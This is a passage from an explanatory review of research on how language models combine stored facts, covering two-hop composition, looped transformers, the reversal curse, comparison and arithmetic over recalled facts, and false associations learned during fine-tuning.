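They then checked whether the model represents a bridge entity in the same way whichever fact leads to it. Suppose Birk employs Ada and also sponsors a chess club. When the model is asked for the city of Ada's employer, one could replace the layer-5 hidden state produced by "Ada" and "employer" with the state produced by the chess club and "sponsor". If the model still answers "Lund", the two states are interchangeable as representations of Birk. Early in training, such swaps usually failed. Swaps with states from composed facts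 began to work as accuracy on II questions rose, and those with states from isolated facts began to work later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. Adding random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model was using that state. The first hop therefore works even for isolated facts, so the failure must be in the second hop.

In the second hop, the upper layers have to look up where Birk is based from the hidden state for Birk. Learning the single fact (Birk, based in, Lund) does not train them to do this, because when the model completes that fact, its lower layers retrieve Lund and the upper layers only convert the hidden state for Lund into the output "Lund".

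If this is right, the upper layers should process single facts in a very simple way. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final hidden state from the layer-5 state with a linear map, which is multiplication by a single matrix. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts and much worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

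Blocking attention in three neighbouring layers at a time showed the same pattern. For single facts, cutting the relation off from the subject did great damage in the lower layers but little in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, cutting the second relation off from the position that holds the bridge entity had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8.

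These experiments describe the division of labour but do not prove that it causes the failures. The best evidence that it does comes from a retraining experiment. The researchers fed isolated facts straight into layer 6 as pairs of hidden states, one for the subject and one for the relation, and trained the upper layers to produce the object. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially, although the model had never seen a two-hop question built from an isolated fact. This diagnosis is close to that of Wang and colleagues, who argue that the upper layers lack a second copy of the fact. Zhang and colleagues also explain why seeing the single fact more often does not create that copy.

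### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer sends the output of a stack of layers back through the same stack. Zhang and colleagues built one by giving the top four layers of their model the same parameters as the bottom four. What the network learned about Birk's city for the first pass is then also available in the second.

This works only if the second pass can handle Birk as a hidden state about as well as the first pass handles "Birk" as a token. Sharing parameters makes the two forms more similar. The researchers compared the bridge entity's hidden state in layer 5, where the second pass begins, with its layer-1 state when it is given as a token. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81 in the looped model and almost exactly 0 in the standard one.

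The looped scores in the table are for a GPT-style network. A Llama-style one reached 83% on IO and 54% on OO questions, and a GPT-style network with only four layers reached about 10% on OO. In a test with sentences about real facts from Wikidata, the GPT-style network got 79% on IO and 66% on OO. The researchers took these facts from a dense part of the graph around 100 well-connected people, so that they could train on 7.2 two-hop questions for every single fact. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a common collection of two-hop questions, so it is unclear how much looping would help with more typical data.

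In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer stack that ran once, twice, four or eight times. When the stack ran once, it never answered questions that combined isolated facts. When it ran twice, it learned to do so after about 7,000 passes over the data, and when it ran four times, after about 2,000. Extra depth alone does not explain the benefit, because an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which uses as much computation as the stack run twice, failed no matter how long they trained it. More repetitions at test time also let looped models handle longer chains than any in their training data, but too many made the answers worse.

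Looping is not always enough, though. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model on two-hop questions about only one of two separate graphs, each with 500 entities. The model answered 71.1% of new questions correctly on that graph, but only 8.3% on the other. On both graphs, the first pass gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1. But the hidden state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's embedding, and the second pass often could not use that state. When the researchers mixed the hidden state and the embedding in roughly equal parts between the two passes, accuracy approached 100% on both graphs without retraining.

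The results probably differ from the earlier ones because the researchers chose the isolated facts differently. Zhang and colleagues and Kohli and colleagues set aside a random 5% of the facts in one graph, so almost every entity still served as the bridge in some training question. In the second graph of Fu and colleagues, no entity served as the bridge in any training question.

Written reasoning avoids both difficulties. Once a model has written "Birk", the word enters the first layer as an ordinary token, and the model can look up Birk's city as it would for a direct question. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on written steps raised accuracy on OO questions to nearly 100%. The filler tokens described in the previous section helped frontier models, but they can't work this way, because the lower layers at a later token don't receive what the higher layers computed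 at earlier tokens.

### Exposure in ordinary sentences

Most of these experiments use artificial symbols, but Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in English in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two equal groups and allowed friendships and enmities only within each group. They then trained GPT-2 models from scratch on five differently worded biographies of every person.

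The researchers added pretraining text that combined two facts for half of the people, called the exposed people. They fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested the models on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed half.

Without any added text, the models correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions and about 1% of two-hop questions in each half. Versions with up to 774 million parameters, six times as many as the smallest, did no better on two-hop questions about the unexposed half.

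The researchers tried nine kinds of added text, which differed mainly in whether they used English sentences or labelled triples and whether they named the bridge entity. For example, "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" names the bridge entity, and removing "Delia Crane" gives the version that omits it. The table shows the share of two-hop questions that the models then answered correctly.

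| Added text about exposed people | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentences, bridge named | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Triples, bridge named | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sentences, bridge omitted | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Triples, bridge omitted | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Sentences, both versions | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Triples, both versions | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Sentences and triples, both versions | 0.76 | 0.01 |
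| All of the above | 0.71 | 0.01 |

No kind of text helped with the unexposed people. Text that always named the bridge entity did not help with the exposed people either, probably because predicting "Ashford" takes only one fact once "Delia Crane" is in the text. A Llama-style model of the same size gave similar results, with a best score of 0.78 for exposed people and at most 0.02 for unexposed people.

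The 0.76 may be weaker evidence of composition than it seems. Fine-tuning had not included the test questions about exposed people, but the added pretraining text covered the whole exposed half, so it probably stated many of the answers outright, in sentences like the one about Marcus Halloway's friend. A model trained on that sentence can recall "Ashford" without having learned who the friend is.

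Another of the paper's results supports the same conclusion. With the most successful mixture of text, the model answered 76% of the two-hop questions about exposed people, but only 60% of those for which it knew both single facts. It must therefore have done better on questions where it was missing a fact, which suggests that it was recalling the combined fact rather than composing it. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2%, even for exposed people, and for unexposed people the compositionality gap was 100% with every kind of text. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text teaches the model associations about particular individuals rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

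### Is exposure necessary?

Karmim and colleagues also conclude that facts must appear in composed text during pretraining before a model can combine them without written steps. This conclusion is too general, since the looped model of Zhang and colleagues answered most OO questions. The two studies do agree on standard transformers trained in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues' standard model never learned to use an isolated fact as the second hop, and Karmim and colleagues changed the text without changing the architecture.

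The unexposed people are also a harder test than OO questions because none of them served as a bridge entity in the added text. This puts them in the same position as the second graph of Fu and colleagues, so plain looping might have helped very little with questions about them.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, showed that even a standard transformer can learn to combine isolated facts. In their symbolic format, a two-hop question consists of an entity and two relations, in positions 1 to 3. They presented each individual fact a second time with a meaningless token in front. For (Birk, based in, Lund), this moves "Birk" to position 2, where the model forms the bridge entity in a two-hop question, and "based in" to position 3, where the second relation appears. On a small graph of 200 entities, the model then reached full accuracy on two-hop questions built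 from isolated facts.

The method still needed two-hop training questions about other facts; without any, the model failed on every kind of two-hop question. It also failed to combine isolated facts when the researchers shifted only those facts and left the composed facts in their usual position. On a graph with 2,000 entities, learning was slower and still incomplete when training stopped.

The layer account does not obviously predict this success, because the lower layers could look up a shifted fact just as they look up an unshifted one. Venuto and Venuto hypothesise that the shared format connects the isolated facts to the composed ones, so that the model treats both alike in the second hop.

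On this evidence, not every fact has to appear in composed text, but the model must learn from some composed examples and have a way to look up the remaining facts from a hidden state. Looping, retraining the upper layers and shifting the facts can each provide that lookup. Ordinary pretraining of a standard transformer includes none of these methods, so the model probably learns to combine facts mainly from composed text.

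Training for longer is not a dependable substitute. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that grokking and the formation of the circuit that combines facts step by step can each occur without the other. Even a grokked model with shared layers may not apply its skill to new facts as expected.

### Why frontier models can combine real facts

Frontier models nevertheless answer many two-hop questions about real facts without writing any steps. One likely reason is that writers often identify people and things indirectly, for example as the wife of a singer or the capital of a neighbouring country, so models get practice in using well-known facts as second hops. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur near each other in long documents could have the same effect.

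Exposure would also explain why the models of Balesni and colleagues could not combine two invented facts from separate documents without written steps, but sometimes succeeded when the second fact was real. The first case corresponds to OO. The second corresponds to OI if pretraining had already prepared the real fact for use as a second hop. By the same reasoning, the models should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented. The comparison is loose because Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones.

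Frontier models also have far more data and more layers, and both matter more as chains get longer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on artificial facts about 500 people linked by 20 relations. With 20,000 two-hop training questions, the models answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. Three-hop questions took ten times as many examples to reach 94.6%. Four-hop questions took two million examples, 100 times as many as two-hop questions, and with one million, accuracy was still only 6.3%.

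Longer chains need more training data mainly because the number of possible combinations of relations grows from 400 for two hops to 8,000 for three and 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places in the chain, the original 20,000 examples were enough for four hops. Training on short chains before longer ones reduced the amount of data needed, but that amount still grew with every hop. Yao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the number of layers has to increase with the number of hops. These results concern new combinations of facts that the model has already practised combining, so isolated facts are an additional problem. The results are also consistent with the steep fall in frontier models' scores with each added hop.

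Training on large amounts of ordinary text does not always teach a model to combine facts. In the two-hop test from *Physics of Language Models*, even 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens could not reliably beat guessing. Any lead the largest transformers had mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The lack of a second copy of the facts in the upper layers cannot explain this, because the prompt contained all the facts and every layer can attend to the prompt. These models seem to have barely learned to chain facts.

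They were also base models, with no training after pretraining. Allen-Zhu, who ran the experiments, thinks such a skill is hard to add later and recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned multi-hop fact retrieval from artificial data designed to teach it. Frontier models may have acquired the skill from scale alone, from such examples or from later training. As Karmim and colleagues point out, nobody outside the companies can determine the cause while the training data remain secret. Frontier models may also have memorised some of their correct answers whole rather than combined facts to reach them.

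If frontier models succeed mainly because of exposure, they should do best with famous facts, which writers combine most often. The evidence so far is mixed. In the January 2026 test, Claude Opus 4 did better when the questions were restricted to better-known facts, but Gemini 3 Pro did not.

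## Reversing, comparing and calculating from known facts

Models often do badly on inferences that need no bridge entity, which suggests that they don't fail on two-hop questions only because their upper layers lack a second copy of the facts. The table gives a rule for each common kind of inference that needs no bridge entity. Its examples also assume that Ada is a civil engineer and has a brother called Nils, born in 1984.

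| Inference | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse relation | IF (x, mother, y) THEN (y, child, x) | Ada's mother is Cleo, so Cleo has a child called Ada |
| Symmetric relation | IF (x, sibling, y) THEN (y, sibling, x) | Ada's sibling is Nils, so Nils's sibling is Ada |
| Comparison | IF (x, birth year, b) and (y, birth year, c) and b < c THEN (x, older than, y) | Ada is older than Nils |
| Arithmetic | IF (x, birth year, b) THEN (x, age reached in year n, n − b) | Ada turned 40 in 2020 |
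| Class membership | IF (x, occupation, civil engineer) THEN (x, occupation, engineer) | Ada is an engineer |
| Negation | IF (x, birth year, b) and c ≠ b THEN NOT (x, birth year, c) | Ada was not born in 1981 |

A comparison question uses two facts but names both people, so the model doesn't have to find a hidden entity. The class rule already includes the link between civil engineers and engineers. If a tester stored that link as a separate triple, the question would have two hops, with "civil engineer" in the middle. Negation works only for relations with a single object. Being born in 1980 rules out being born in 1981, but Birk can employ people besides Ada. For the same reason, reversing a question can change the number of right answers, since Ada has one employer but Birk may have thousands of employees.

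### The reversal curse

Reversal is the best studied of these inferences. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 90 facts about fictional celebrities. For a third of the facts, the training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another third, they put the description first. The rest appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order in which it appeared.

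When the question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description, which is harder to match word for word, 50% of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was at most 0.1%. If the model had to supply a name that had come first in training, the right name was no more probable than a random one. The result was the same with more data, with other training settings and with a Llama model.

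The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it could name the child for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. The 33% covers only facts that GPT-4 could state in the other direction, so it failed to reverse about two thirds of the facts it knew.

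This second test is less conclusive than the first because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data and may have trained the model not to answer questions about private individuals, such as the mother of a film star. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why one direction need not teach the other

In next-token training, the loss for a sentence is the sum of −log P(token | earlier tokens) over its tokens. For "Ada's mother is Cleo", the term that trains the model to predict Cleo is −log P(Cleo | Ada's mother is). The answer to "Who is Cleo's child?" depends on P(Ada | Cleo's child is), which is not in that sum. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on the sentence may add information about Cleo to the model's representation of Ada, but does not directly train the model to add information about Ada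 to its representation of Cleo.

Training on one sentence often improves predictions about others, so a missing term does not by itself prove that the model will fail. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts does fail on reversed questions, because it gives the right answer exactly the same score as every other candidate of the same kind.

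They also prove that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" solves the problem, although these sentences contain no information about who is married to whom. A simplified version with one couple shows how this can happen. Let the columns of a 2×2 matrix stand for the name in the question and the rows for the name in the answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the entry from Alice to Bob to 1. Let t be the entry from Bob to Alice, which the model needs for the reversed question.

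In this setting, training favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that fits the data. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be smaller when the rows resemble each other. If the other two entries are 0, the norm is 1 + t (for t ≥ 0), so training leaves t at 0. The identity sentences set those two entries to 1. For t between 0 and 1, the norm is then √(4 + (1 − t)²), which is smallest at t = 1, so the matrix that training favours now includes the reverse fact.

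The proof assumes fixed attention and exactly opposite vectors for "husband" and "wife", which real models are unlikely to have. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on such sentences, it answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without those sentences.

### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A reversed question can differ from the training sentence in two ways. It can ask for the entity that came first, and it can use the inverse relation, such as "child" instead of "mother". Suppose a model has seen only the sentence "Cleo is the mother of Ada". Four questions separate the two changes:

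| | Answer comes last in the training sentence | Answer comes first in the training sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation | Cleo is the mother of whom? (Ada) | Who is the mother of Ada? (Cleo) |
| Inverse relation | Who is the child of Cleo? (Ada) | Ada is the child of whom? (Cleo) |

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, using GPT-2-style models that they trained from scratch on sentences made from knowledge graph triples. Most of the text stated relations in both directions, such as "father" and "son". For 500 small graphs, the researchers left out the inverse statements and tested whether the models could infer them.

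The models could apply the inverse rule. At best, they answered more than 95% of inverse questions correctly when the answer came last in the training sentence. They were far less accurate when the answer came first, whether the question used the inverse relation or the original one. Results were similar for symmetric relations, such as "friend". The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both word orders.

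This report counts a fact as stated however it is worded, so a wrong answer to a question in the top row is a recall error, and only the bottom row tests inference. Many failures attributed to the reversal curse are therefore recall errors, including the failure to say who directed "A Journey Through Time" after training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington. A model that cannot start from the second entity will fail in the right-hand column even if it has learned the inverse rule.

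Models still needed varied data to learn the rule. Zhu and colleagues also put facts about entirely new people in the prompt and had the models complete the inverse statement. Accuracy was 95% with 10,000 training graphs and ten differently worded versions of each, but fell to 13.5% with only one version. With 200,000 graphs, models did well on such prompts but correctly answered fewer than 5% of inverse questions about people from the training data, probably because the models were too small to memorise so many names.

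### Training changes that help

The direct remedy is to present the facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on each text forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. Other methods change what the model predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

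*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined what such training teaches. The study fine-tuned BERT, an older model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, and Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary left-to-right model. Gemma's training examples gave each sentence with words hidden, then in full. On the fictional celebrities from the 2023 experiment, BERT reversed 86.4% of the test facts and Gemma 45.0%. On comparisons between invented things, BERT scored 60.2% and Gemma 16.7%. Standard next-token training gave scores close to zero. The two models differ in much more than their training method, so these scores do not show which method is better.

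When the researchers never hid the first entity in a sentence, accuracy fell to 0% on every data set where they tried it. They also found that the network's internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and no simple linear mapping seemed to connect them. The models had apparently stored the reverse as a second fact instead of learning to use one fact in both directions. Storing both fixes the wrong answers but takes twice the storage, and it gives little reason to expect the model to reverse a fact it was trained on in only one direction.

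Ma and colleagues' identity sentences train the model to predict "Alice", but never from "Bob", so a model does not always need practice at the exact reverse prediction. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also overcame the curse without reversed data, using a design that learns by predicting internal representations. We cannot tell from either result how well the method would work in pretraining a frontier model.

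### Models of 2025 and 2026

Reversal is a moderate weakness in recent models rather than a complete failure. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could reproduce each fact when given the article text before it. They then asked about the fact in the article's order and in reverse, adding details where a reversed question would otherwise have had several right answers.

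Without written reasoning, GPT-5 got 82.9% of the reproducible facts right in the original order and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. Reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5's scores by about 12 percentage points in the original order and 19 in reverse, which left a gap of about two points. These are real facts, though, so they may well appear in the opposite order in another document.

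Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models were given four possible answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only struggle to recall the answer. But the options include the name that the model would otherwise have to recall. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson helped to form can start from the option "Love and Money" and recall that band's bassist, which requires the association only in its original direction. Success on multiple-choice questions therefore does not prove that the model has stored the reverse association.

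The same possibility may explain part of the benefit of written reasoning, since a model can write down likely bands and check each one. The researchers, however, think that reasoning mostly helps the model retrieve the stored fact, because it helped much more with facts the model could reproduce than with facts it could not.

### Comparing and calculating

Word order cannot explain every failure. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tests whether models can use facts they recall almost perfectly. The researchers generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, and trained GPT-2-style models on several versions of each biography. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people and tested them on 50,000 others.

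Even retrieving part of a fact could be difficult. A model might give a person's full birth date but not the birth year alone, which came last in the date. If the biographies always named the company before the city it was in, models answered well when they had to give the company first but badly when the city had to come first.

The classification and comparison tasks used birth months and university subjects. Each of the 100 subjects had an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. For the written step in the last column, the model only named the month or subject before answering. All figures are for models fine-tuned on questions about 50,000 people.

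| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | With written step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than another? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What remainder does the subject's score leave when divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is this person's subject luckier than another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

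Direct answers about whether a month was odd or even were only 75.9% correct with questions about 10,000 people, even though there are only twelve months to classify. Accuracy at comparing subjects without a written step stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million training examples. Practice with written steps also did little to improve direct answers, raising accuracy on the subject comparison from 53.9% to 55.0%.

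The difficulty is probably similar to that of a two-hop question. Unless the model writes down "October", it has to find the month and then use it in the remaining layers. However, a transformer can learn direct comparison, as the models of Wang and colleagues did after very long training on an artificial graph.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar weakness in GPT-4. The model compared the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1950 with 71.1% accuracy, but this fell to 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910, although it could state the dates 99% of the time. They suggest that the difference reflects the amount of training data. It may instead arise because dates within one decade are closer together, so knowing roughly when someone lived helps less. Newer models are better at some calculations of this kind, such as adding two recalled numbers, as described earlier.

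The last task, inverse search, was to find a person from their attributes. Accuracy was near zero even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It improved only when the biographies put some of the attributes before the name. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry when given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. It could supply the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time.

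### The same facts in the prompt

A model that cannot reverse a fact from its training may reverse it easily when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found accuracy of at least 96.67% in that case, even for a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to other inferences. It compares Gemini 1.5 Flash fine-tuned on a data set with the same model given that data set in its prompt, or a subset if the data set was very large.

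The model scored nearly perfectly on the fictional celebrities when the facts were in the prompt, and close to zero after fine-tuning. The prompt's advantage was smaller for reversed comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but large for syllogisms, in which the model had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Some syllogisms used "no" instead of "all". This was the only form of negation in the study, which therefore provides little evidence about whether models can deny a false birth year.

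A fourth data set described 110 categories of animals and objects, with every noun, verb and adjective replaced by an invented word. The model had to infer, for instance, that a kind of animal has the properties of its class. Putting the facts in the prompt again gave better results than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms. Fine-tuning alone still did better than chance on reversals, but the other documents may have let the model infer the answer indirectly. The model struggled with both methods when it was given only the class a category belonged to.

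For simple reversals, the difference shows fairly well where the failure lies. The model must have the rule, since it can apply it to facts in the prompt, and it must have stored something about the fact, since it can answer in the original order. But it can't retrieve the fact from its parameters starting from the other name, whereas attention can find a sentence in the prompt from either name. The category results show that this explanation has limits, because having the facts in the prompt does not guarantee a correct deduction.

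The finding also suggests a remedy. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out inferences from the training data and added them to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on this expanded set often made a model at least as accurate as it was with the original facts in its prompt.

### Ignorance or hallucination

One can object that failing to reverse a fact is ignorance, not hallucination, because a model can fail without stating anything false. In an example of the reversal curse from *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-4 correctly names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but when asked who her son is, it replies that it doesn't have the information.

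The objection is right about such replies, but most studies don't report how many there were. Berglund and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer "I don't know" if necessary but reported only how often it was right, so the 67% of reversals it failed is an upper limit on its hallucinations in that test. Zhu and colleagues, Coda-Forno and colleagues, and Allen-Zhu and Li also report accuracy without separating wrong answers from abstentions. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, so the model could not abstain. After fine-tuning on the celebrities, it always gave a higher probability to wrong names that it had learned to produce in training than to the right one. This shows a strong bias towards false answers, but not that the model would have asserted them in conversation.

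Only one of these six studies, by Calderon and colleagues, labels unattempted answers, and it groups them with answers that the grader could not verify. The researchers left out this group and partly correct answers when grading, which together made up less than 5% of responses. So when GPT-5 failed on a reversed question, it had usually given a wrong name. However, the prompts asked for the answer alone, which may have reduced the number of unattempted answers.

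The objection is weaker for comparison and arithmetic. If a model can produce two people's birth dates but identifies the younger person as the older, its answer contradicts those dates, which is more than a failure to find a fact. In a yes-or-no test, a guess will hide this error about half the time.

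## False rules learned from facts that occur together

Models often fail to draw valid conclusions from facts they have learned, and they also draw invalid ones. Suppose the training data include the facts that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. A model may infer that Raul speaks French, which is a reasonable guess. If the data instead include the facts that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, the model may infer in the same way that Raul codes in Java.

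Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model relies on facts from its training that do not appear in its prompt, or context. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) traces the term to a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues and lists later cases. In one, training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it act as if it came from that century in other ways too. Two-hop questions also test out-of-context reasoning if the model has to recall both facts.

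Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that one mechanism produces both the good inference about Raul and the bad one.

### One true association and four false ones

They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about 100 fictitious people. For each association they tested, they divided the people into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a first fact, such as being born in Brazil, and a second fact, such as coding in Assembly. The training data included the first fact for all 100 people but the second for only four people in each group. They then tested the models on the second fact for the other 80 people.

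The association between cities and languages was true. A second version paired the same cities with the wrong languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The other three associations linked country of birth to programming language, profession to a disliked colour, and sport to music.

For each question, the researchers ranked ten candidates by the probability the model gave them. The candidates were the five possible first facts and the five possible second facts, and rank 0 was the most probable. The table shows the mean rank of the expected answer over three runs.

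| Model | City and language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Ranking the ten candidates at random would give a mean rank of 4.5. But a model that had learned only that the answer is a programming language, not a country, would average 2, so 2 is the fairer benchmark. Of the 20 results for false associations, 17 are below 2 and ten are below 1. OLMo's 0.15 means it ranked the expected programming language first at least 85% of the time, because every miss adds at least 1 to the total. The three results above 2 provide no evidence that the model learned the association.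 Two of the three come from the wrong languages, where the new pattern contradicts what the models had already learned about the cities.

The figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and association and reported the one that gave the lowest rank on the test questions. The results for the false associations are better evidence that fine-tuning taught the models a rule than the near-perfect scores for the true one. The models presumably knew from pretraining that Parisians speak French, so they may not have needed the four examples.

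Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 500 real names, pairing ten birthplaces at random with ten sports and giving both facts for half of the people. The mean ranks were between 0.68 and 3.30. Ordering the 20 candidates at random would give 9.5, and knowing only that the answer is a sport would give 4.5. Llama's result of 2.29 is very weak evidence, though, because its standard error was 4.26.

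### Why the association spreads to new people

To explain these results, Huang and colleagues analyse a transformer with a single attention layer. A value matrix V turns the tokens that the model attends to into vectors, and an output matrix O turns those vectors into scores for the possible answers. If the attention is fixed, only the product W = OVᵀ matters. W has a row for each answer and a column for each subject and relation, and the score is a sum of two entries:

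score(answer) = W(answer, subject) + W(answer, relation)

The paper compares two versions of this model. Training adjusts O and V separately in the factorised version, as in real transformers, and adjusts W directly in the combined version. Both versions can represent the same functions if O and V are wide enough, so any difference in what they learn must come from training.

Many matrices fit the training data. Under long training, gradient descent favours small matrices among those that give every right answer a margin of at least 1 over every other answer. The two versions differ in what counts as small. The combined version minimises the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The factorised version minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which also appeared in the analysis of the reversal curse. This is because training keeps O and V small,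 and for a given product of the two, the lowest possible value of (‖O‖² + ‖V‖²)/2, with Frobenius norms, is the product's nuclear norm.

To see why this matters in a simplified case, suppose a group of four people lives in Paris and the training data include the language of only one of them. Each entry below is how far a person's column raises the group's own answer above the other groups' answers.

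| | Alice (both facts) | Raul (city only) | Third person (city only) | Fourth person (city only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language | 1 | t | t | t |

Training requires the entries marked 1 to be at least that large, but it does not require t to be anything above zero. If the other entries stay at 1, the two norms are:

Frobenius norm² = 5 + 3t²

nuclear norm² = 5 + 3t² + 2√3 · |1 − t|

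The Frobenius norm is smallest at t = 0, because no training sentence mentions Raul's language and any non-zero entry would increase the norm. The combined version therefore gives every language the same score for Raul, and its answer is a guess. The nuclear norm has an extra term that shrinks as the two rows become more alike. The nuclear norm is smallest at t = 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the factorised version favours French for Raul.

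The theorem gives the general result. Let m_train be the number of people in each group with both facts in the training data, and m_test the number with only the first. Under some regularity conditions, the factorised version gives the expected answer for the second group of people a margin of at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

For one trained and three untested people this is √(1/3), or 0.58. For the 4-to-16 ratio in the experiment with large models, it is 0.5. Huang and colleagues also trained both versions on 20 groups of four people, where one person in each group had both facts. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the factorised one could answer questions about the other people. A further proof shows that letting the combined version learn its attention does not help, at least from a symmetric starting point.

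The theorem doesn't depend on what the words mean, so replacing "French" with "Java" throughout leaves the calculation unchanged. The combined version never infers that Raul codes in Java, but it can't infer that he speaks French either. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for another simplified type of learner. Learners of this type that generalise well must also rely on spurious correlations, while an extreme version that only memorises its examples avoids them but hardly generalises.

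### From one layer to large models

A one-layer linear model leaves out most of what might prevent a large model from learning a false rule. It starts with no knowledge that would make Java a less plausible consequence of living in Paris than French. Its groups are equal in size, its rule has no exceptions, and the proof for the factorised version assumes fixed attention. The theorem also gives the same bound for every association with the same proportions, whereas the large models' mean ranks for false associations ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent alone can produce a bias towards false rules, but not that this bias explains what large models do.

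In the one-layer model, Raul's column comes to resemble Alice's; the model doesn't look up Paris and then the language of Paris. This may be why models succeed here, where four people in each group demonstrate the conclusion, although they failed on two-hop questions with an isolated second fact.

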